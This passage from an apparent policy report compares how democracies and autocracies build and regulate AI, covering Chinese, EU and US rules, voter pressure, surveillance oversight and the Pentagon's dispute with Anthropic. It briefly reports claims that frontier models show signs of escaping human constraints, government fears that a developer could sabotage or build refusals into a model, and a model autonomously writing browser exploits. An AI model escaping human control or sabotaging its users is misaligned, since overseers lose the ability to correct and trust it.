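earlier. If models depended on computing power alone, China's would be about two years behind, yet every estimate above puts them less than a year behind. This is awkward for anyone who thinks that autocracy cripples invention. But national totals are a poor guide to what one laboratory spends on training, and American companies use much of their capacity to serve customers.

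Following is also cheaper than leading. A developer can read what the leader publishes, or train its own model on the answers of the leader's model, a method called distillation. The short lag therefore shows that Chinese companies can keep up, but it doesn't show that they would have made the same advances first. Imitation can't fully explain how they keep up, because French, German and Japanese companies can read the same papers and have not kept up as closely.

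A comparison of democracies and autocracies should adjust for China's chip shortage if it is meant to test whether autocracy makes researchers less inventive, but not if it is meant to test whether autocracies end up with worse models. The United States restricts chips to China mainly because it sees a military rival, and China's form of government is part of why it does. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. If democracies withhold chips from a country because it is an autocracy, the shortage is one of the disadvantages of autocracy, even though it has nothing to do with expropriation or fear.

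Differences in capital and talent are also hard to attribute to regime type. Many Chinese AI companies have struggled to raise money without American investors, whom US Treasury rules now restrict. American laboratories can recruit worldwide and employ many researchers born in China. Some of those researchers left for better pay and others for more freedom, and only the departures for freedom are an effect of regime type.

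### Countries without a frontier laboratory

Outside the United States and China, V-Dem counts 86 democracies and 91 autocracies, none of which has a laboratory at the frontier. Two countries drawn at random from all 179 would include one democracy and one autocracy about half the time. One American and one Chinese success is therefore what one would expect if regime type made no difference, and two successes are too few to reveal even a large effect.

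Countries that have not built frontier models are better evidence about explanations other than regime type. Germany, Japan and Britain are rich democracies with strong universities and secure property rights, but none has a home-grown company at the frontier. Russia has an authoritarian government, good mathematicians and a large security budget, but no frontier laboratory. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates have none either, despite plenty of capital and energy. The United States and China differ from all of these in the size of their economies, which gives their companies a large home market and many engineers and investors. India has a large population but is much poorer, and its regime type is disputed, since V-Dem has classed it in recent years as an electoral autocracy and EIU as a flawed democracy.

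A large economy is not enough to produce a frontier laboratory. The European Union's combined economy is similar in size to China's, but its companies still face many national markets. Most of the 177 countries without a frontier laboratory are too small or too poor for anyone to expect one, so the useful comparison is among perhaps a dozen states. Of these, France is the democracy closest to the leaders and the United Arab Emirates is the closest autocracy, which again provides little evidence about the effect of regime type.

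Some AI companies are also hard to assign to a single country. Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, is based in London but belongs to an American company. Liu and Turobov's *AI supply chain country report* (2026) accounts for this by recording where companies are based separately from where they operate, across 137 elements of the supply chain. Swiss companies hold nine positions in that chain, but only one of these is in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one, though four are located in Vietnam. Liu and Turobov add that having a company based or operating in a country does not by itself give the government control.

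A state without a laboratory can also download a model. In tests by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, without human help. A six-month-old model may be good enough for many police and intelligence purposes.

### What AI readiness indices add

Indices of AI readiness cover far more countries than any list of frontier builders. Sadegh-Zadeh, Kello and colleagues (2026), in *Is a new world order taking shape in the age of AI?*, compared five measures, including the Government AI Readiness Index, which scores 193 governments from 0 to 100, and a United Nations index of online public services. The measures agree closely. Their Cronbach's alpha, a standard gauge of consistency, is 0.93. For $n$ measures with an average correlation of $\bar r$,

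$$\alpha = \frac{n\,\bar r}{1 + (n-1)\,\bar r}$$

so with five measures, 0.93 implies an average correlation of about 0.73. But some of this agreement is automatic, because several of the indices count the same things, such as internet access and education.

High agreement also doesn't mean that the indices measure the ability to build AI. These are some of the 2023 scores:

| Country | Readiness score, 2023 | Company at the frontier in late 2026 |
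|---|---|---|
| United States | 84.8 | Yes |
| Singapore | 82.0 | No |
| United Kingdom | 78.6 | No (Google DeepMind is American-owned) |
| Finland | 77.4 | No |
| France | 76.1 | No |
| Netherlands | 74.5 | No |
| China | About 70 | Yes |

China came around fifteenth, behind several countries that have never trained a frontier model. The main problem with the index is that it measures whether a government is prepared to use AI, counting skills, infrastructure and institutions but not control over chips. Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues acknowledge that many high-scoring countries depend on imported computing power. The scores are also from 2023, before DeepSeek's breakthrough.

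China also loses points in the index for its record on open government and ethical AI. The readiness score therefore partly measures government openness, so a finding that democracies score higher would be partly circular.

Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues observe that the Emirates and Estonia both lead in AI readiness despite their different political systems, and infer that they have investment in common. Two small, well-connected states are weak evidence for that inference, but they show that neither kind of regime prevents a government from preparing to use AI. The study's evidence over time is weaker still. Countries with higher readiness have better online services, but when a country's readiness rose between 2019 and 2023, its services did not measurably improve the following year. National wealth or administrative capacity could explain both higher readiness and better services.

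## Rules for AI in China, the European Union and the United States

A government's power over privately built frontier models depends largely on what the law requires of their developers. The rules of China, the European Union and the United States only partly fit the common prediction that autocracies regulate AI to keep political control, while democracies regulate it to protect rights and safety.

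### China tests what a model says

China has no general AI law. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), has issued rules for one kind of AI at a time. The first, in force since March 2022, cover the recommendation algorithms that decide what people see on platforms such as Douyin. Companies whose algorithms could sway public opinion must enter them in a state registry. They must also promote "positive energy" and let users turn off personalised recommendations. According to Singer and Sheehan, platforms added the off switch, but requirements such as promoting "positive energy" were too vague to enforce. The rules mattered more as practice for the CAC, which learned what information to ask for and later adapted the registry to generative AI.

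Rules on "deep synthesis", China's term for deepfakes, followed in January 2023. They require labels on AI-generated media and real-name registration for deepfake services. Since September 2025, another regulation has required AI-generated media to carry both a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata.

The Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company can train and test a model internally without permission. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes any general chatbot, the company must carry out a security assessment and file with the CAC. The model's output must uphold "core socialist values" and must not, for example, incite people to overthrow the socialist system.

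A technical standard from February 2024 turned that phrase into a test, and a national standard largely kept the test in late 2025. The assessor draws at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. With 1,000 questions, a model that answers acceptably 88 percent of the time has about a 3 percent chance of passing, while one at 92 percent has about a 99 percent chance. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions and may refuse no more than 5 percent of a set that it should answer. Some questions in the second set are about China's political system and history, so a developer can't pass by making the model refuse everything political.

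The original April 2023 draft of the Interim Measures was much harsher than the final text. It would have made developers guarantee the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data and outputs, which Singer and Sheehan call effectively impossible. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published proposed changes, while Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. The final text adopted many of the scholars' suggestions.

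Filing also gives a company access to government customers. In its 2025 guidelines, the Cyberspace Administration of China tells government offices to use only filed models for general work such as answering questions and drafting documents.

If a model causes harm after release in China, the victim can sue, but has to show that the provider was at fault. This rule for generative AI services comes from a Supreme People's Court opinion described in Yablonskaya (2026), *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*. According to the official commentary, the more autonomous a system is, the more care its developer and provider owe relative to its user. These are ordinary liability rules that would also fit in a democracy.

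### The European Union tests what a model could do

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to postpone parts of the Act mainly covered high-risk uses such as hiring software and did not change these dates.

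The EU's AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold. It must then test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

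The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk broadly enough to cover risks to public health, safety, public security and fundamental rights. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which singles out weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation.

Developers do not need the European Commission's permission to release a general-purpose model. After release, the Commission can demand information, evaluate the model and order the company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine the company up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

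### The United States relies on promises and state laws

The United States has no federal law on frontier models. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026), sets up a voluntary scheme. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to help decide which models are capable enough in cybersecurity to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Under the order, nothing in this scheme authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

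The White House finalised the details of its framework for testing AI models in August but had not published them by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount* (2026). Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, objected that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, also reports that critics fear the government is quietly choosing who gets a head start. China publishes its rules for filing a model, although they are vague, so the usual contrast in openness between the two countries is reversed on this point.

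On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, signed a two-page accord that creates no legal duties. The companies promised internal controls on their models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee this work. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

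The binding rules come from the states. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using at least $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if harm is imminent, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The law also protects whistleblowers. It does not prescribe specific tests or require a way to shut a model down, and a California Assembly committee analysis described it as "very light-touch". Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*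 (2025) compares the two.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and the final version, from March 2026, closely follows California's law, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. Large developers must publish frameworks and follow them. Unlike California's law, the Act gives the state's financial regulator broad powers to write further rules and enforce them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The requirements could become stricter without another vote by legislators. The Act caps penalties at $1 million per violation (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*).

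It is uncertain whether these state laws will survive. In December 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Federal law overrides conflicting state law (pre-emption), but an executive order is not an act of Congress and can't repeal a state law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, has opposed every federal attempt at pre-emption since that order and still argued in late November 2026 that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

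Congress could settle the matter. In June 2026 Trahan and a Republican, Jay Obernolte, proposed suspending state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In return, their draft offered federal rules that go beyond California's in some ways, including mandatory third-party audits, transparency reports, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, according to EY, a consultancy. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Whether pre-emption would reduce regulation therefore depends on what Congress puts in place of the state laws.

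### One model in three systems

Suppose a company with annual revenue of $10 billion trains a chatbot with $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations and wants to offer it to the public everywhere. A regulator might worry that the chatbot answers questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre frankly, or that it can find unknown flaws in software and write programs that exploit them.

| | China | European Union | US federal government | California |
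|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Security assessment and filing | Notification, documentation and risk tests | Voluntary access for up to 30 days | Published safety framework and transparency report |
| After release | Stop and report illegal output, label content | Report serious incidents, keep reducing risks | Voluntary audits under the accord | Report critical incidents |
| Power to stop the model | Before and after launch | After release | None under these rules | None under SB 53 |
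| Frank answers about Tiananmen | Grounds for refusal | Legal | Legal | Legal |
| Skill at hacking | No specific test in the exam | Must assess and reduce the risk | NSA may assess it | Must explain how it handles the risk |

In China, the model's answers about Tiananmen would prevent the service from launching. The company could train the model to refuse such questions, or add a filter, and try again. The hacking skill might cause less trouble, because nearly all of the 31 risks listed in the technical standard concern the content of a model's answers, such as political content, discrimination, business secrets and privacy. A model can answer every test question acceptably and still be good at breaking into computers.

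In the EU, the model could launch once the company had tested it and judged that it had reduced the risk of cyberattacks enough. If the Commission disagreed, it could order the company to withdraw the model, but by then people might have been using it for weeks. With an open-weight model, withdrawal would achieve little because people would already have copies.

The US government could ask for early access, and the company could decline. In California, the company would have to publish its framework and follow it. If it didn't follow the framework, the state could seek a fine but could not use SB 53 to block the model. New York will add its own duties in January. A $1 million fine would be 0.01 percent of this company's revenue, while the EU's maximum fine would be 3 percent, or $300 million. State fines can add up over several violations, but the company would probably worry more about bad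 publicity.

### Control, rights and safety

The best evidence for the prediction is that only China would stop this model because of its political answers. The effect shows in how often Chinese models refuse political questions. The prediction is less accurate about the rest of Chinese law. The exam also covers ethnic and sex discrimination and violations of privacy, and its list has more entries on discrimination than on core socialist values. Chinese users can also switch off recommendations, a choice that many users elsewhere would like. These rules protect people from companies but do little to protect them from the state, as one would expect if the government wants to restrain companies and keep its own powers.

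In November 2026, Chinese officials announced plans for AI legislation and for safety standards covering AI systems from development to use. The standards are meant to address, among other things, the possibility that AI escapes human control, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of news reports. The plans have no timetable. In the same month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which described frontier models as already showing signs of escaping human constraints and said that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese publication.

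It is hard to tell how much of this is about safety in the Western sense. According to a translator's note to the CAC's guidelines, the Chinese word *anquan* means both protection from accidents and protection from enemies, so a "safety standard" can serve either purpose. The Communist Party insists on controlling society, which gives it its own reasons to fear a technology that nobody controls. The motive may not matter much, because a rule requiring developers to check whether a model can escape supervision would be useful even if officials wrote it mainly to protect the party. The more serious doubt is whether such a rule will appear, since an essay and an announcement do not bind any developer.

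China is also trying to shape rules abroad. Its market regulator says the country has led the development of 78 international AI standards and, with several other countries, drafted a guideline on generative AI risks such as deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models (*China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua). The number of standards is weak evidence of influence, because 49 of them are for particular sectors such as smart cities and manufacturing, and companies can usually ignore an international standard unless a government or customer insists on it.

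Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement (9.5 of 57.5 points) and still released a model far better at hacking than its predecessor. Because the weights are public, someone with the right data could also train the missing skills back in.

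Even so, Moonshot accepted a worse score because of a safety concern that Chinese law does not specifically require tests for. It may have wanted to reassure foreign customers or prepare for future rules, and one company's choice is weak evidence about a regime. American companies' promises under the September accord are also voluntary. Developers in both countries mostly decide for themselves how careful to be about the danger that most concerns Western safety researchers.

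Democratic governments also sometimes regulate political content. A US executive order from July 2025 requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. This is much weaker than China's rule because it applies only to government purchases, not to models sold to the public. But developers who want federal contracts still have a reason to care how officials judge their models' politics.

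The EU and the United States, both democracies, are close together on political speech, and China is far from both. On the state's legal power over a developer, however, the EU is closer to China. Both impose binding duties on general-purpose models and can take one off the market, while the American government imposes no federal duty and relies on consent. Developers in China must ask permission first, while those in the EU may face an order later. That difference is important, but it is arguably smaller than the difference between either system and the American one. Companies in the EU can also challenge an order before independent courts.

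Industry pressure looks similar everywhere. China softened its 2023 draft, California replaced a strict bill with a light one, and New York's governor had her state's law rewritten to resemble California's. Each government had companies it did not want to drive away or hold back. Singer and Sheehan argue that Chinese officials loosen control when they fear falling behind, and this explanation also fits a democracy. Trump's June order credits American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to impose "overly burdensome regulation".

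### Voters and the pressure to regulate

If democracies do regulate AI for safety, the obvious explanation is pressure from voters. Worried voters can punish a government that ignores AI's risks, whereas an autocrat has less to fear from public opinion. This explanation holds only if people in democracies are warier of AI than people in autocracies, and if politicians act on that wariness.

There is some evidence that they are warier. *Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) compared EIU democracy scores with an online survey of 48,340 adults in 47 countries, conducted between November 2024 and January 2025. The table shows how much a country's average attitude changes, on 1-to-7 scales, for each additional point on the 10-point democracy index. The controls are income per head, age, sex, education and how much people know about AI.

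| Attitude | Democracy score alone | With all controls | Standard error with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of AI | −0.133 | −0.046 | 0.018 |
| Belief that AI is trustworthy | −0.173 | −0.068 | 0.022 |
| Trust in AI | −0.179 | −0.044 | 0.032 |

Most of the raw gap disappears once the controls are included, and the remaining gap in trust is no longer statistically significant. With the controls, a democracy score five points higher, roughly the difference between a weak hybrid regime and a full democracy, goes with only 0.2 to 0.3 points less enthusiasm. This link remains when Kiss and Rosa-García leave out China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt. It also remains when they use democracy scores from 2017, before the AI boom, so AI's own effects on democracy are unlikely to have created it.

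The full model uses 11 explanatory variables but covers only 47 countries, which makes its estimates fragile, and Kiss and Rosa-García warn against reading them as causal. They suggest that people who live under opaque governments get used to unexplained decisions and so mind opaque software less. Some respondents may also be falsifying their preferences, because they think it wiser to say they approve of AI when their government promotes it as a national mission. Online surveys in poorer countries also tend to reach educated city-dwellers, who may like AI more than other people there do.

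The second half of the explanation is even weaker, because public opinion alone does not explain which democracies regulate. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast and only 8 percent said too slowly. Majorities in both parties were worried, yet the federal government had spent the previous year trying to weaken state AI laws. The EU passed its AI Act before AI became a major election issue.

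Elections can turn public opinion into political pressure, and the American midterms of November 2026 were the first large test of this for AI. Democrats won both houses of Congress, which lets them investigate the administration, write laws and block nominees (Franzen, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, 2026). Gage (2026) reports in *The AI factions* that 56 percent of voters in an NBC exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judges that AI decided few races outside local contests and ballot measures. Both can be right, because a voter can call half a dozen issues "major" in an exit poll and still choose a party over the cost of living.

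The evidence from campaign spending is also inconclusive. Gage counts $72.3 million of spending by groups focused on AI, of which $44.4 million came from groups that want more safety or more restraint on the industry and $27.9 million from groups that want less regulation. Two of the restraint groups tried to defeat 11 candidates, all of whom lost, but some would probably have lost anyway because the election swung so far towards one party.

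American voters had their clearest say on data centres, opposing the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, by Gage's count. Hashim quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45 percent of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity. If that happened, voters would slow frontier development more than any safety law has, though by restricting data centres rather than the models themselves. A Chinese county has no equivalent way to refuse a data centre that Beijing wants.

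New federal rules on models also look more likely. Hashim expects Congress to pass a law in early 2027 that requires testing and approval for the most powerful models and has narrower pre-emption than Obernolte and Trahan's bill. If Democrats hold 56 Senate seats, as he estimates, they would need only four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most Senate bills require. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so they would need 11 Republican senators and, if they hold the 261 House seats he considers possible, 29 Republican representatives. The outcome therefore probably depends on Trump, who has so far preferred promises to rules. Hashim thinks Trump might sign, because the election defeat could cost his advisers their jobs and the companies are already toning down their opposition.

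Such a law would make the United States the second of the three, after China, to require approval before release. The American government would presumably test models for skill at hacking or making weapons, while China tests mainly for forbidden speech. A licensing power is easier to redirect than to create, and a later administration could try to add political conditions. Whether it succeeded would depend on Congress and the courts.

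China's leaders face no such election, but they do watch for discontent. AiSeek reports that the plans announced in November include monitoring AI's effect on jobs and protecting workers who lose theirs. Workers already lead a large share of the protests recorded in China, so the government has a reason to respond to public worries about AI before people protest. It has less reason to respond to worries about privacy or censorship, because people with those worries seldom have a safe way to complain.

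## Democratic oversight of AI used by police, spies and armed forces

Rules for AI developers mostly do not cover the state's own use of AI. The EU's AI Act, for example, does not apply to systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. The restraint on a democratic government in such areas is oversight, meaning that legislatures, courts, auditors, regulators, the press or contract terms check the executive's use of a technology. Democracies and autocracies buy much of the same equipment, so if regime type affects how they use it, oversight is probably a large part of the reason.

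### How oversight is supposed to work

AI is a dual-use technology, meaning it has civilian uses as well as military, policing or intelligence ones. This makes it harder to oversee than a missile, because legislators who approve money for office software may not realise that the software can also search for faces. The table lists the main checks and two things that weaken them.

| Check | How it should work | How secrecy weakens it | How private suppliers weaken it |
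|---|---|---|---|
| Authorising law | Legislators decide what an agency may do | Few people know how the agency interprets the law | Agencies buy data they would otherwise need a warrant to collect |
| Budget control | Legislators refuse money or attach conditions | Classified budgets hide single programmes | AI arrives as an upgrade to an existing contract |
| Courts | Judges approve searches and hear complaints | People cannot sue over surveillance they don't know about | Companies call their software a trade secret |
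| Inspectors | Independent officials examine files and systems | Their findings stay classified | The company holds the logs and test results |
| Disclosure | Agencies publish what they use and how often | Security exemptions cover the most sensitive uses | Freedom-of-information laws seldom reach companies |
| Contract terms | A supplier forbids certain uses | The supplier can't see what the agency does | The agency can find a less demanding supplier |

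These checks depend on each other. Suppose half of all abuses come to light, a court or committee takes up half of those, and half of its decisions change what the agency does. Then only one abuse in eight leads to a correction. Secrecy does the most damage because it reduces how many abuses come to light. In February 2013, for example, the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to foreign-intelligence surveillance because the lawyers and journalists who brought it could not prove that the government had intercepted their messages.

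### American surveillance after Snowden

Four months later Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents showing that the agency was collecting records of millions of Americans' phone calls. The programme had formal oversight, since a special surveillance court had repeatedly approved it and the intelligence committees in Congress knew about it. But the court and the committees relied on a secret interpretation of Section 215 of the Patriot Act that most people would not have recognised from reading the law.

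Oversight ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records, a programme of little value, but only after a leak made it public. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, found no case in which the records had made a concrete difference to stopping a threat to the United States. An appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law had never authorised the programme. Congress then passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which left the records with the phone companies and required the government to get a court order for specific searches. The act also let outside lawyers argue before the surveillance court. The NSA gave up the replacement programme in 2019, and the authority behind it lapsed in 2020.

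Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has proved more durable. It lets the NSA collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a warrant for each target. The NSA also collects the messages Americans send to those foreigners, and the FBI can search the collected data for an American's name. By the government's count, the FBI ran roughly 3 million such searches in 2021 and about 57,000 in 2023. More than half of the 2021 searches came from one hacking investigation, but the FBI had also changed its software so that agents no longer searched this data by default.

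Courts were much slower. The FBI arrested Agron Hasbajrami, a New York resident, in 2011, and prosecutors told him about the Section 702 surveillance only after he had pleaded guilty. A judge ruled in December 2024 that searches for his messages had violated the Constitution, but she allowed the evidence. In January 2025, President Trump removed the oversight board's three Democrats, leaving it without a quorum.

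Section 702 expired in June 2026 after Congress failed to act, CBS News reported in *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring*. Surveillance continued because existing court orders allow it until 17 March 2027, according to Sledge (2026) in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. Democratic support for renewal had collapsed after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official loyal to him, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily. Congress let the law lapse partly because many members distrusted Pulte.

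The argument over Section 702 in late 2026 is about when to renew it. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a Republican senator's plan to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill before the new Congress meets. Jim Himes, the Democrat in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, which oversees the spy agencies, also wants to renew it before the new members arrive, because he expects "a very different 702" next year. The midterm elections improved reformers' chances. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat who has long wanted the FBI to need a warrant, told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform.

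AI makes the details of a reform more important. The current search rules assume that an agent is looking for a particular person. It is unclear how they would apply to a language model that read everything in the database and reported patterns.

### Live face recognition in Europe

The EU has tried to set limits before the technology spreads. Since 2 February 2025 the AI Act has banned police from using live face recognition in public places, with exceptions for three purposes:

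- finding missing people and victims of crimes such as kidnapping and trafficking
- preventing a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life
- locating suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

A country that wants to use the exceptions must pass its own law. Police must assess the effect on people's rights and get permission from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency, they can start without permission but must apply for it within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, police must stop and delete the results, but a one-day demonstration could be over by then.

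The bigger gap is that the ban covers only live use. Police who film a crowd and search the recording the next day face looser rules, even though the delay makes little difference to a protester who fears punishment. The European Commission proposed postponing the part of the Act that contains those rules.

Hungary tested the EU AI Act's limits on face recognition in March 2025, when its parliament allowed the authorities to ban Pride marches and let police use the technology to identify participants. Attending a banned march was a petty offence, far below the Act's threshold for live face recognition, though the government could argue that the threshold did not apply because police would search the images afterwards. Well over 100,000 people marched in Budapest that June, and police then announced that they would not penalise them, probably more because of the crowd's size than because of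 the Act.

Britain, which is outside the EU, has no specific law on police face recognition. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used it unlawfully, partly because officers had too much freedom to decide whom to look for and where. The force rewrote its policy and kept using the technology, which has spread since the ruling. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) count 13 British forces that use face-recognition vans and describe a patchwork of recommendations that still leaves operators wide discretion.

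### AI in American immigration enforcement

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents use a phone app, Mobile Fortify, to photograph people in the street and compare their faces with government databases. According to a Department of Homeland Security document that became public in 2025, people cannot refuse a scan, and the government keeps the photos for 15 years, even those of citizens. Someone the app misidentifies may be detained before they can see a lawyer, so a court can do little to prevent the mistake.

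Local governments have had more success with number-plate cameras. The company Flock Safety has cameras in more than 6,000 American cities, and its customers include police, shops and homeowners' associations. Some states restrict the use of plate data for immigration enforcement, but Sania and colleagues report that federal agencies got around these laws through informal arrangements with people who had access. Officers must record a reason for each search, but many entries are too vague for an auditor to tell whether the search was proper.

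In August 2025 an Illinois state audit found that Flock had given US Customs and Border Protection access to Illinois data in breach of state law. Flock paused its pilot projects with federal agencies, and some towns, including Evanston, cancelled their contracts, but the overall network kept growing. Still, a town that owns the cameras can switch them off even if the national government objects, which a Chinese county could hardly do.

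### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026, the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, clashed with Anthropic over contract terms as a check on its use of Claude. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the history, most of which both sides accept.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than it gave other customers, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. In autumn 2025 the defence department asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

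Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not anticipate when they wrote existing laws. For example, an agency may be able to legally buy location records on millions of people. Analysts could never read them all, but a model could combine them with other data into a profile of each person.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. Otherwise he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. On 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth said that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation as a supply chain risk followed on 3 March.

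Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation, that it wanted a role in approving military decisions, and that it had become hostile in the press. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation. Press reports in the court record link that operation to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

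The evidence for sabotage was weak. Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it, and cannot see what officers ask it. The government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael told Amodei in an email about a new contract, "I think we are very close here." His claim about an approval role has slightly more support. He says Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the department would have to call them for permission to make an exception. Having to call would be a serious problem in combat, but Anthropic was offering to relax a ban, and the department could have rejected the offer without calling the company a saboteur.

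Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function |
| Ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by 2–1 |
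| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for its criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Chance to respond | Anthropic should have had one first | A chance afterwards was enough |

The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the wider law's definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and the department can't use an old version forever. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Katsas as saying that the department therefore "reasonably feared" that the company would build in refusals. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at deliberate subversion and deceit, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms.

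At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). That worry is reasonable, but it applies to every supplier of language models, including those that replaced Anthropic.

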